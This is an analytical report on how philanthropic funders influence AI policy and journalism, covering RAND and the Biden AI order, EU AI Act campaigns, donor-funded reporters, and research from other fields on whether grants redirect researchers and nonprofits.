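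In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny about the order in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for its safety section. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it.

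Readers can check that last claim by comparing the numbered proposals in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with the text of the order (Federal Register, 2023).

| Alstott's proposal | Closest part of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large jobs | Owners report them, and cloud companies would have to identify foreign customers |
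| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect them |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | Nothing similar in the parts on model reporting and biological risks |
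| Suppliers of synthetic DNA must check their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to do so |
| Synthetic DNA above a set length must be screened for dangerous sequences | A framework encourages screening, and federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it |

Alstott's proposals and the order overlap heavily in subject, but Cruz overstated the match. Alstott wanted a system in which outside assessors could stop the release of a dangerous model, but the order only required companies to submit reports. If RAND had controlled the text, the order would probably have included its most important demand.

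The shared threshold of 10^26 operations looks like a smoking gun, but it is weaker than that. Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system. Anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would probably have picked the same one. The thresholds for computing clusters differ. Alstott suggested more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A leading chip of 2023 could manage about 10^15, so the order's threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 chips, ten times RAND's:

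10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000

Matheny supplied better evidence of RAND's involvement. The Washington Examiner reported that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order, which can also be true if his colleagues did the work. RAND's contribution is therefore well established, but its size is unclear.

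The role of Open Philanthropy's money is less clear. The October gift was almost two-thirds of the $16 million that Cruz cited, and it came too late to pay for most of the work on an order signed that month. The April gift came early enough, but Matheny (2023) had already warned a Senate committee on 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, that AI was advancing faster than government could adapt. Open Philanthropy said it made the gift because it admired Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. It seems to have chosen someone who already held these views, though the money may have let RAND assign more people when the White House wanted drafts. RAND's accounts for that summer would show who paid for their time.

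An older grant, to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, may have mattered more. Matheny founded the center, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). After joining the White House in 2021, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, a colleague from the center, to help with AI policy, and Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports. People from a center that Open Philanthropy had funded were already in senior jobs when AI suddenly became urgent.

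Even in this case, the funder may have chosen people who were headed for government anyway. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had worked on these questions for his whole career and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he was at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month.

President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This ended the requirement that companies share safety test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for such reports but had not put it into force. In May 2025, the department said it would also revoke a rule from late in Biden's term on exports of chips and AI models, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

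In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes this voluntary and states that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, although the focus has moved from safety to cybersecurity. The administration had also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

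Early testing partly returned after the donor-backed staff in the Biden White House had left, which suggests that the models' growing abilities would have pushed any administration in this direction. RAND and others may still have affected how quickly officials could respond, by leaving them with proposals they could adapt.

### Two bans in the EU AI Act

European institutions publish their negotiating positions, so a law's development is easier to trace than that of a White House order. Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund campaigned for bans on several uses of AI, including live facial recognition by police in public places and emotion recognition, which is supposed to detect people's feelings from their faces, voices or bodies.

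| Stage | Live facial recognition by police | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Banned, with exceptions for serious cases | Mostly allowed if people know about it |
| Position of national governments, December 2022 | Banned, with somewhat wider exceptions | Mostly allowed if people know about it |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned outright | Banned for police, at borders, at work and in education |
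| Final law, 2024 | Banned, with exceptions for serious cases | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

European Digital Rights ran a campaign called Reclaim Your Face, and Access Now ran another against biometric surveillance. According to the European AI & Society Fund, Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the AI Act, publicly credited the campaigns with helping to bring facial recognition into the negotiations. Credit from a decision-maker is more persuasive than a grantee's own claim, though politicians have reasons to be generous to campaigners.

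The idea of a ban predated the fund's grants, so the fund cannot have supplied it. Reclaim Your Face began in November 2020, before the fund's first grantees started their funded work in 2021. The Commission had already considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places in an early draft of its 2020 policy paper on AI. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban, and that October Parliament passed a resolution against police use of the technology in public. By then the grantees were seeking restrictions that powerful official bodies also supported.

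National governments then won back the police exceptions. The final wording on facial recognition is close to the Commission's first draft, with some extra safeguards. Parliament's outright ban lasted about six months before the December negotiations largely reversed it, so a fund that counted its successes in the autumn of 2023 would have recorded the ban as a win.

Emotion recognition is a better case for lasting influence, because the Commission's draft had no ban on it at work or in schools. Technology companies had argued that the software could help autistic people. Access Now and European Digital Rights contacted disability groups, including the European Council of Autistic People, and found them sceptical. The civil society coalition then used these groups' views in its position on the law, a specific step that a company lobbyist would be unlikely to take.

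The data protection authorities had also asked for a ban on emotion recognition in 2021, with exceptions for some health uses, so Parliament could have taken the idea from them. A researcher could compare the wording of members' amendments with papers from the grantees, the authorities and the companies, and ask parliamentary staff which papers they used. Police and border agencies can still use emotion recognition, although the law treats it as high-risk.

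Lawmakers also narrowed a third demand, for assessments of how AI affects people's rights. Parliament wanted almost every organisation using high-risk AI to carry one out. The final law requires them mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit or for life and health insurance. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the high-risk rules, including these assessments, were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk uses until as late as December 2027.

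Grants probably helped most by allowing small groups to keep working throughout three years of negotiation. Supporters of human rights inside the institutions could supply ideas and votes, but they could not pay someone at an anti-racism network to read every draft.

### Paying for reporters

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists at outlets including Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, a group mentioned in the story, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

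Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said the organization "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor, said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors, but would not discuss the arrangements on the record.

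The people and organisations in this case have unusually close connections. The Coefficient spokesperson who answered Tani was a former executive editor of Time, which has had four fellows. Semafor, where Tani works, also briefly had a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics specialist declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

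There is little sign that donors direct the coverage. Nobody has produced instructions from them, and fellows have written critically about Anthropic, in which Coefficient's main donor invested early. Some fellows have also written positive stories about AI. By Tani's account, OpenAI objected to the funding but did not dispute the reporting.

A second possibility is that Tarbell chooses reporters who are already worried about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare them with articles by other technology reporters, who also write a lot about deepfakes, self-harm involving chatbots, and data centres' electricity use. If 40 percent of fellows' stories concerned AI's dangers, compared with 38 percent for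 other AI reporters in the same newsrooms, the fellowship would mostly be adding more of the usual coverage. If the figure for other reporters were 15 percent, Tarbell's selection or training would probably matter.

The third explanation doesn't require bias. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, so it might not have paid for another AI reporter itself. A newsroom with an extra AI reporter will publish more about AI, and some of it will be about problems. Funders can set the agenda this way without breaching an editorial firewall.

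Funding for AI journalism is growing. Tarbell went from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, including grants to newsrooms. The pledge is 20 times Humanity AI's grant to the Pulitzer Center.

Grants to newsrooms could create more dependence than fellowships do. A newspaper can let a fellow leave without changing its budget, but if a grant pays half the salaries on its AI desk, it will need the grant renewed. An editor might hesitate to investigate the donor, even if the donor would never object. Disclosing the funding with every relevant story, before anyone complains, would at least let readers judge for themselves. Tani thought editors should consider going further and turning down donor-funded reporters, given how little the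 public trusts the media.

### The argument over legitimacy

People would still disagree about whether private donors should have this much influence even if researchers could trace every dollar. Rob Reich's complaint that foundations use tax-favoured money and answer to almost nobody applies to AI funders. If a donor's deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $10 million gift for AI fellowships costs the Treasury $3.5 million that Congress never decided to spend on them. Companies cannot deduct their lobbying costs, but they can deduct much of what they spend on research and advertising.

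Elected officials made the final decisions in these cases. A senator can ignore a fellow, Biden could have rejected RAND's drafts, and Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. This answers the claim that donors were governing, but it does less to address Reich's worry about priorities, because busy officials tend to choose among proposals that someone has already prepared.

Reich defends foundations on the grounds that they can back long, risky experiments, and DNA screening fits that defence well. Screening is meant to prevent a pandemic that may never happen, so few voters ask for it, and a company that pays for strict checks may lose customers to one that does not. A donor-funded fellow in a Senate office fits less well, because the fellow takes part in the daily work of deciding rather than giving elected officials a study to consider.

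Some opponents make the harsher accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Cruz argued that large AI companies were using staff paid from outside the government to advance an "anti-competitive agenda" in the Biden administration. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear. Others call the safety groups astroturf, meaning campaigns that wealthy sponsors disguise as popular movements. Cruz also suspected foreign influence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) announced a request for the Justice Department to investigate, among others, a British research centre that had lobbied in Washington.

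Several facts behind the capture charge are true. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million when he transferred it to charity in 2025. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of the five trustees overseeing Anthropic, though he had stepped down by the end of 2023, well before Cruz wrote to RAND. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls Buchanan had helped design. These were serious conflicts of interest, whether or not anyone acted on them.

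But Cruz's letter was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI also threatened some of the nonprofit critics the funders supported and complained about a reporter they had helped to pay, which suggests that the funders were not working for the AI industry as a whole. The narrower charge that the network favours Anthropic over its rivals is harder to dismiss, although Alstott's proposals could have held back Anthropic's models too.

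Horizon and RAND do not claim to speak for a mass movement, so the astroturf label describes them poorly. Hidden sponsorship is a fairer complaint, because millions of dollars have reached Horizon through donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

The critics also disagree about what the donors wanted. Politico's sources feared that talk of distant catastrophe would spare companies from regulation now. Cruz feared that it would lead to too much regulation, and linked RAND's work to government censorship. Both could be partly right about different grants, but they cannot both be right about the main purpose of the same fellowship.

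Defenders say that companies have far more money. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 on all issues, including AI, while Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. This is a good case for some counterweight, though a fellow inside an office may have better access than several lobbyists outside it. Being outspent also doesn't make foundations representative, because they don't have members who elect their leaders, as trade unions do.

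Better government records could settle part of the dispute. Agencies had finished the order's tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, which led Cruz to suspect that they had relied on outside-paid staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The hiring figure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show who did the work. According to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024), Congress's auditors had found in 2022 that the federal personnel office lacked data on how often agencies used such arrangements. A public list of outside-paid officials, with each one's employer, donor and assignment, would let both sides argue from the same facts.

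## What statistical and historical studies outside AI show

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets money aside for medical topics it thinks too few scientists are studying, and calls for applications. These calls work much like a foundation's open call, but the NIH has issued hundreds of them and kept records of who applied. AI funders have published no comparable records, so the best measurements of how grants affect research and policy come from other fields.

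### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses 453 of these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic. Software scored how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier papers, giving the most weight to rare topics that appeared in both.

The calls varied in how much money they offered and how close they were to each scientist's work. Myers could therefore measure how much a scientist's chance of applying rose with the money offered and fell with distance from their work, and how much extra money made up for a given distance. The estimate also allows for competition, since generous calls attract rival applicants.

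Money had surprisingly little effect on which topics scientists chose. A funding call had to offer about four times as much to make up for one standard deviation of distance, which is a fairly small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and whose obvious next project would be a similar trial of a dengue vaccine. Persuading the virologist to work instead on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would take roughly four times the funding.

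A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost of redirecting an established medical scientist at $1 million a year. That implies an ordinary grant of about $333,000 a year and a total of $1.33 million a year, or $4 million over three years. At that price, Humanity AI's $10 million open call could redirect two such scientists.

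The closeness of a funding call to scientists' existing work mattered much more than money. Being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of closeness, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

The exact price of redirecting scientists is uncertain because the NIH did not choose its topics at random. Its staff told Myers that they often used calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If scientists had avoided those topics because they were unpromising, redirection would look more expensive than it usually is. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups. Scientists may already like some of these topics, which would make redirection look less expensive than it usually is.

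The calls also tended to be broad. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, but the NIH call for a Zika vaccine also covered many other infections. Many scientists could have applied without changing their plans much. A foundation's call for work on "AI and society" is at least as broad.

Redirecting research can still be worth the extra cost. Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and their higher productivity may more than make up for that cost.

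These results come from established researchers in a field where a single piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000. A graduate student choosing a first topic has much less to give up. This is an argument for the fellowships and training that catastrophic-risk funders pay for, and against using bigger grants to get professors to change topics, although Myers did not study students separately.

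### Do nonprofits echo their donors?

When a US agency proposes a regulation, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final rule. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined whether nonprofits' comments follow the interests of their corporate donors. The study combined comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax returns of large companies' foundations. Its sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

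A bank and a housing charity may both comment on mortgage rules every few years, even if no money passes between them. Bertrand and colleagues therefore tested whether each such pair was more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a grant, or the year after, than in that pair's other years. In an average year, 17 or 18 of every 10,000 possible pairs commented on the same rule. A recent grant was associated with about 13 more per 10,000, an increase of 76 percent.

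The timing suggests that the grants had an effect. If companies and charities were simply drifting towards the same subjects, grants made just after a comment should also have predicted shared comments, but in the strictest comparison they did not.

The content of the comments changed much less. After a recent grant, the similarity between a pair's comments was 6 percent of a standard deviation higher than usual. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The estimate is imprecise, and a separate test found no sign that grants made the two comments more similar in tone.

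Regulators seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16 percent of a standard deviation, or about six percentiles, more similar to these companies' comments than to other companies' comments. Agencies that usually name commenters named these companies about a third more often. The result held after Bertrand and colleagues accounted for the companies' lobbying budgets. But an agency can discuss a comment at length to reject it, and the study did not measure changes in the rules.

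Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change their comments to please donors (roughly, redirection), or companies may find nonprofits that already agree with them and pay when their support is most useful (roughly, selection). In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing. The next year, both warned that a proposed mortgage rule would lead to large down payments and shut some buyers out. The institute had good reason to say this even without the donation, and the researchers do not accuse either organisation of deception.

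The Florida conference of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a US civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. It then filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. Its director later said the group had to support the utilities if it wanted the money.

Selective funding can mislead a regulator even if no grantee changes its view. Suppose five housing groups support a bank's position, five oppose it, and none can afford to comment. If the bank funds only its supporters, the regulator hears from five apparently independent groups, all in favour.

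These results may not apply to private foundations, because companies often have a direct financial interest in the rules they comment on. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, so even among companies, most giving seems to have other motives. The MacArthur Foundation has no product to protect, but if it funded only groups that wanted stricter AI rules, it could still give regulators a distorted picture of opinion among nonprofits.

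Pooled funds would make a study like this harder to repeat. The researchers could connect donors to grantees because each corporate foundation lists its grants on its tax return, but a pool's grants appear only on its sponsor's return. A regulator would have to find the fund's own announcements to learn who had paid for a comment on AI.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* makes a well-known argument that the NAACP's biggest funder was a principal cause of a change in its agenda. In the early 1920s the NAACP's main concern was lynching. It lobbied for a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House but died in the Senate, and in 1923 it won a Supreme Court ruling that a trial dominated by a mob was unfair. By the mid-1930s its lawyers were concentrating on segregated schools, the campaign that led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

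That funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland set it up with a $1 million inheritance he did not want, and told the directors not to use the money to control anyone's policy. Its first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, supported the anti-lynching campaign. In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that they or their committees had sponsored.

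Francis used both organisations' archives to reconstruct how the NAACP's largest grant took shape:

- In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and also sat on the fund's board, gave the fund five recommendations. Anti-lynching work came first and school funding last.
- In October 1929 a committee of the fund proposed spending about $300,000 on civil rights. Lynching received $10,000, the smallest item in the budget.
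- In March 1930 Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the fund's board, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White eventually sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, adding, "I have no pride of authorship."
- The final plan offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing. It included no campaign against racial violence.

Francis also coded the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

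The fund had so much power because the NAACP had few alternatives. No foundation had supported it before, and no donor had given it $1,000 or more.

The letters are better evidence than the minutes, because a board that receives an education grant has to discuss it, even if its members still care most about lynching. Recorded lynchings also fell during the 1920s, which might have made the subject less urgent for the board, though most of the fall came years before the minutes changed. The final choice to focus on schools was partly the NAACP's. After the Great Depression shrank the fund's assets, the fund cut the plan to schools and transport and approved only $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's lawyer, then decided to concentrate on schools.

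The main published challenge to Francis comes from the legal historian John Fabian Witt, who had suggested that the NAACP co-opted the Garland Fund, rather than the other way round. Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) covers their exchange. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) now prefers to call the result "mutual remaking". Through the fund, civil rights groups learned about organising from trade unions, and unions learned how badly white workers' racism would hinder them.

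There is good evidence that the NAACP changed the fund. A 1924 memo to guide the fund's directors put labour first and the protection of minorities third. By 1930 a committee that included Johnson wanted to spend all the remaining money on the rights of African Americans. The board approved the $100,000 plan by six votes to five, over the opposition of Communist Party members and their allies, who preferred other Black organisations.

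This does not answer Francis's central point. Johnson helped win the money for the NAACP, but he and White had much less say over what it was for. Their letters suggest that they accepted the plan without being persuaded by it, so a funder can change what an organisation does without changing its leaders' minds.

Francis goes too far in writing that *Brown* would never have happened without the fund. The reduced grant came about 20 years before the ruling, and the NAACP might have found other money for the same lawsuits.

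Witt also reports that the fund's committees had almost complete control over grants in their subjects, and that a growing share of the money went to projects insiders had sponsored. The fund had almost no staff, so it relied on directors who knew a subject because they were involved in it. AI funders have more staff but face a similar problem, because the people best able to judge a safety proposal often know the applicant.

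Witt also doubts the common claim that US tax law has pushed movements towards lawsuits by making them cheaper to fund. If a movement needs lawsuits and organising in fixed proportions, savings on lawsuits can pay for more of both. This argument applies less well to AI policy, because private foundations cannot earmark any savings for lobbying.

### Foundations that work together

The Garland Fund was a single funder, so it cannot show what happens when several foundations coordinate. *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (Tim Bartley, 2007) studies a group of American foundations that coordinated their grants during the 1990s to help build forest certification. In this system, independent inspectors approve timber from well-managed forests so that buyers can choose it.

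The foundations supported certification bodies, but also environmental groups whose protest campaigns gave retailers a reason to buy certified wood. By funding several kinds of organisation at once, the foundations created a system in which even their most confrontational grantees supported a market-based solution without having to become more moderate. Bartley challenged an older view that foundations mostly tame the movements they fund.

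Bartley studied one system that had become established, so the case cannot show how often such efforts fail. Governments had also failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in 1992, and that failure would have made a private scheme more attractive whatever the foundations did.

In *The Expanding Role of Philanthropy in Education Politics* (2014), Sarah Reckhow and Jeffrey Snyder looked for coordination among the 15 largest American education foundations by comparing their grants in 2000, 2005 and 2010 and mapping which foundations supported the same organisations. Over the decade the foundations increasingly funded the same grantees. They also gave more support to national advocacy groups and to organisations that compete with traditional public school systems, such as charter schools.

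Shared grantees are weak evidence of coordination, because some overlap will happen by chance. If two foundations each choose 20 of the same 100 groups at random, they will share four on average. If they share 12, they may have planned it together, copied each other or independently noticed the same strong applicants. Reckhow and Snyder showed that education foundations increasingly funded the same groups, but three years of grant records cannot show why, or what education policy would have looked like otherwise.

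### More amplification than persuasion

Most of this evidence suggests that funders find it easier to amplify existing work than to change people's minds. Myers found that scientists mainly seek funding for topics close to their own. Bertrand and colleagues found that grantees became much more likely to join debates their donor was involved in, but that what they wrote shifted only slightly. The forestry and education foundations relied heavily on organisations that already wanted change, though they also helped new ones grow.

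The NAACP is the main exception, probably because of its finances. It could refuse the Garland Fund's terms only by giving up the largest donation anyone had offered it, whereas a scientist who ignored a targeted NIH call could still apply for an ordinary grant on a topic of their choice. Redirection seems to work best on organisations with one possible donor and urgent plans they cannot otherwise afford.

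The best reason to think that coordination increases foundations' influence is that it can leave groups seeking grants with fewer alternatives. If ten foundations have different priorities, a group can take its plan to whichever likes it most. Once the foundations agree on shared priorities, the group may have to adopt them or go without funding. Coordination can also let foundations pay for all the parts of a larger project, as they did in forestry. However, none of the five studies compared coordinated funders with similar funders who worked separately, so the size of the effect is unknown.

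### How AI differs

Rival funders weaken any one foundation's influence. A group that studies AI and jobs can approach Humanity AI's members, some catastrophic-risk funders and perhaps, before long, Anthropic's public benefit fund. Groups with narrower interests have less protection. Coefficient Giving supplies most catastrophic-risk funding, so an organisation that works only on deceptive AI models may be almost as dependent as the NAACP was. The two families of funders can also weaken each other in policy debates if their grantees give officials conflicting advice.

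Very large company budgets also weaken foundations, mainly by giving researchers another employer and another source of grants. In policy, they may partly have the opposite effect, because officials who distrust what companies tell them have more reason to listen to independent groups, many of which are funded by foundations.

Companies also fund nonprofits. Bertrand and colleagues found that the link between corporate grants and shared comments was stronger in industries dominated by a few firms, as advanced AI is. But they found weak evidence that grants had less effect on whether research and policy groups commented, perhaps because these groups comment often anyway. The OpenAI Foundation's 163 community grantees would be a good group to study. If they began commenting on AI rules soon after receiving their grants and mostly agreed with OpenAI, the pattern would resemble the one in other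 industries, though it would not prove that the foundation had intended it.

Foundations probably have more influence when research moves fast, at least while a topic is new. Many AI safety researchers entered the field recently, so they have spent fewer years on one topic than a senior virologist has. They can often change direction without building a new laboratory, although some need a lot of computing power. A foundation that pays for the first workshop or set of tests may shape what newcomers treat as normal. This influence can also be short-lived, because new models may make a three-year project outdated before it ends.

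Foundations probably have less influence when a subject gets a lot of public attention. When few people care about a subject, a funded report may be the only one an official reads. AI now gets wide news coverage, and companies, unions, parents and voters all press officials about it. A foundation can therefore take little credit for putting AI on the agenda, though its grantees may still influence technical details that most of the public ignores. Donors also try harder when a subject gets attention. In the study of US regulations, the link between grants and shared comments was strongest for the rules that attracted the most comments from nonprofits.

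The political climate also matters. Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies led by Republican appointees seemed less responsive when a company's grantees supported its comments. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) argues more broadly that research has recently had little effect on policymakers and judges driven by ideology, and that the people now running the federal government are openly hostile to mainstream philanthropy. If so, American foundations may have more success with AI policy at the state level than at the federal level.
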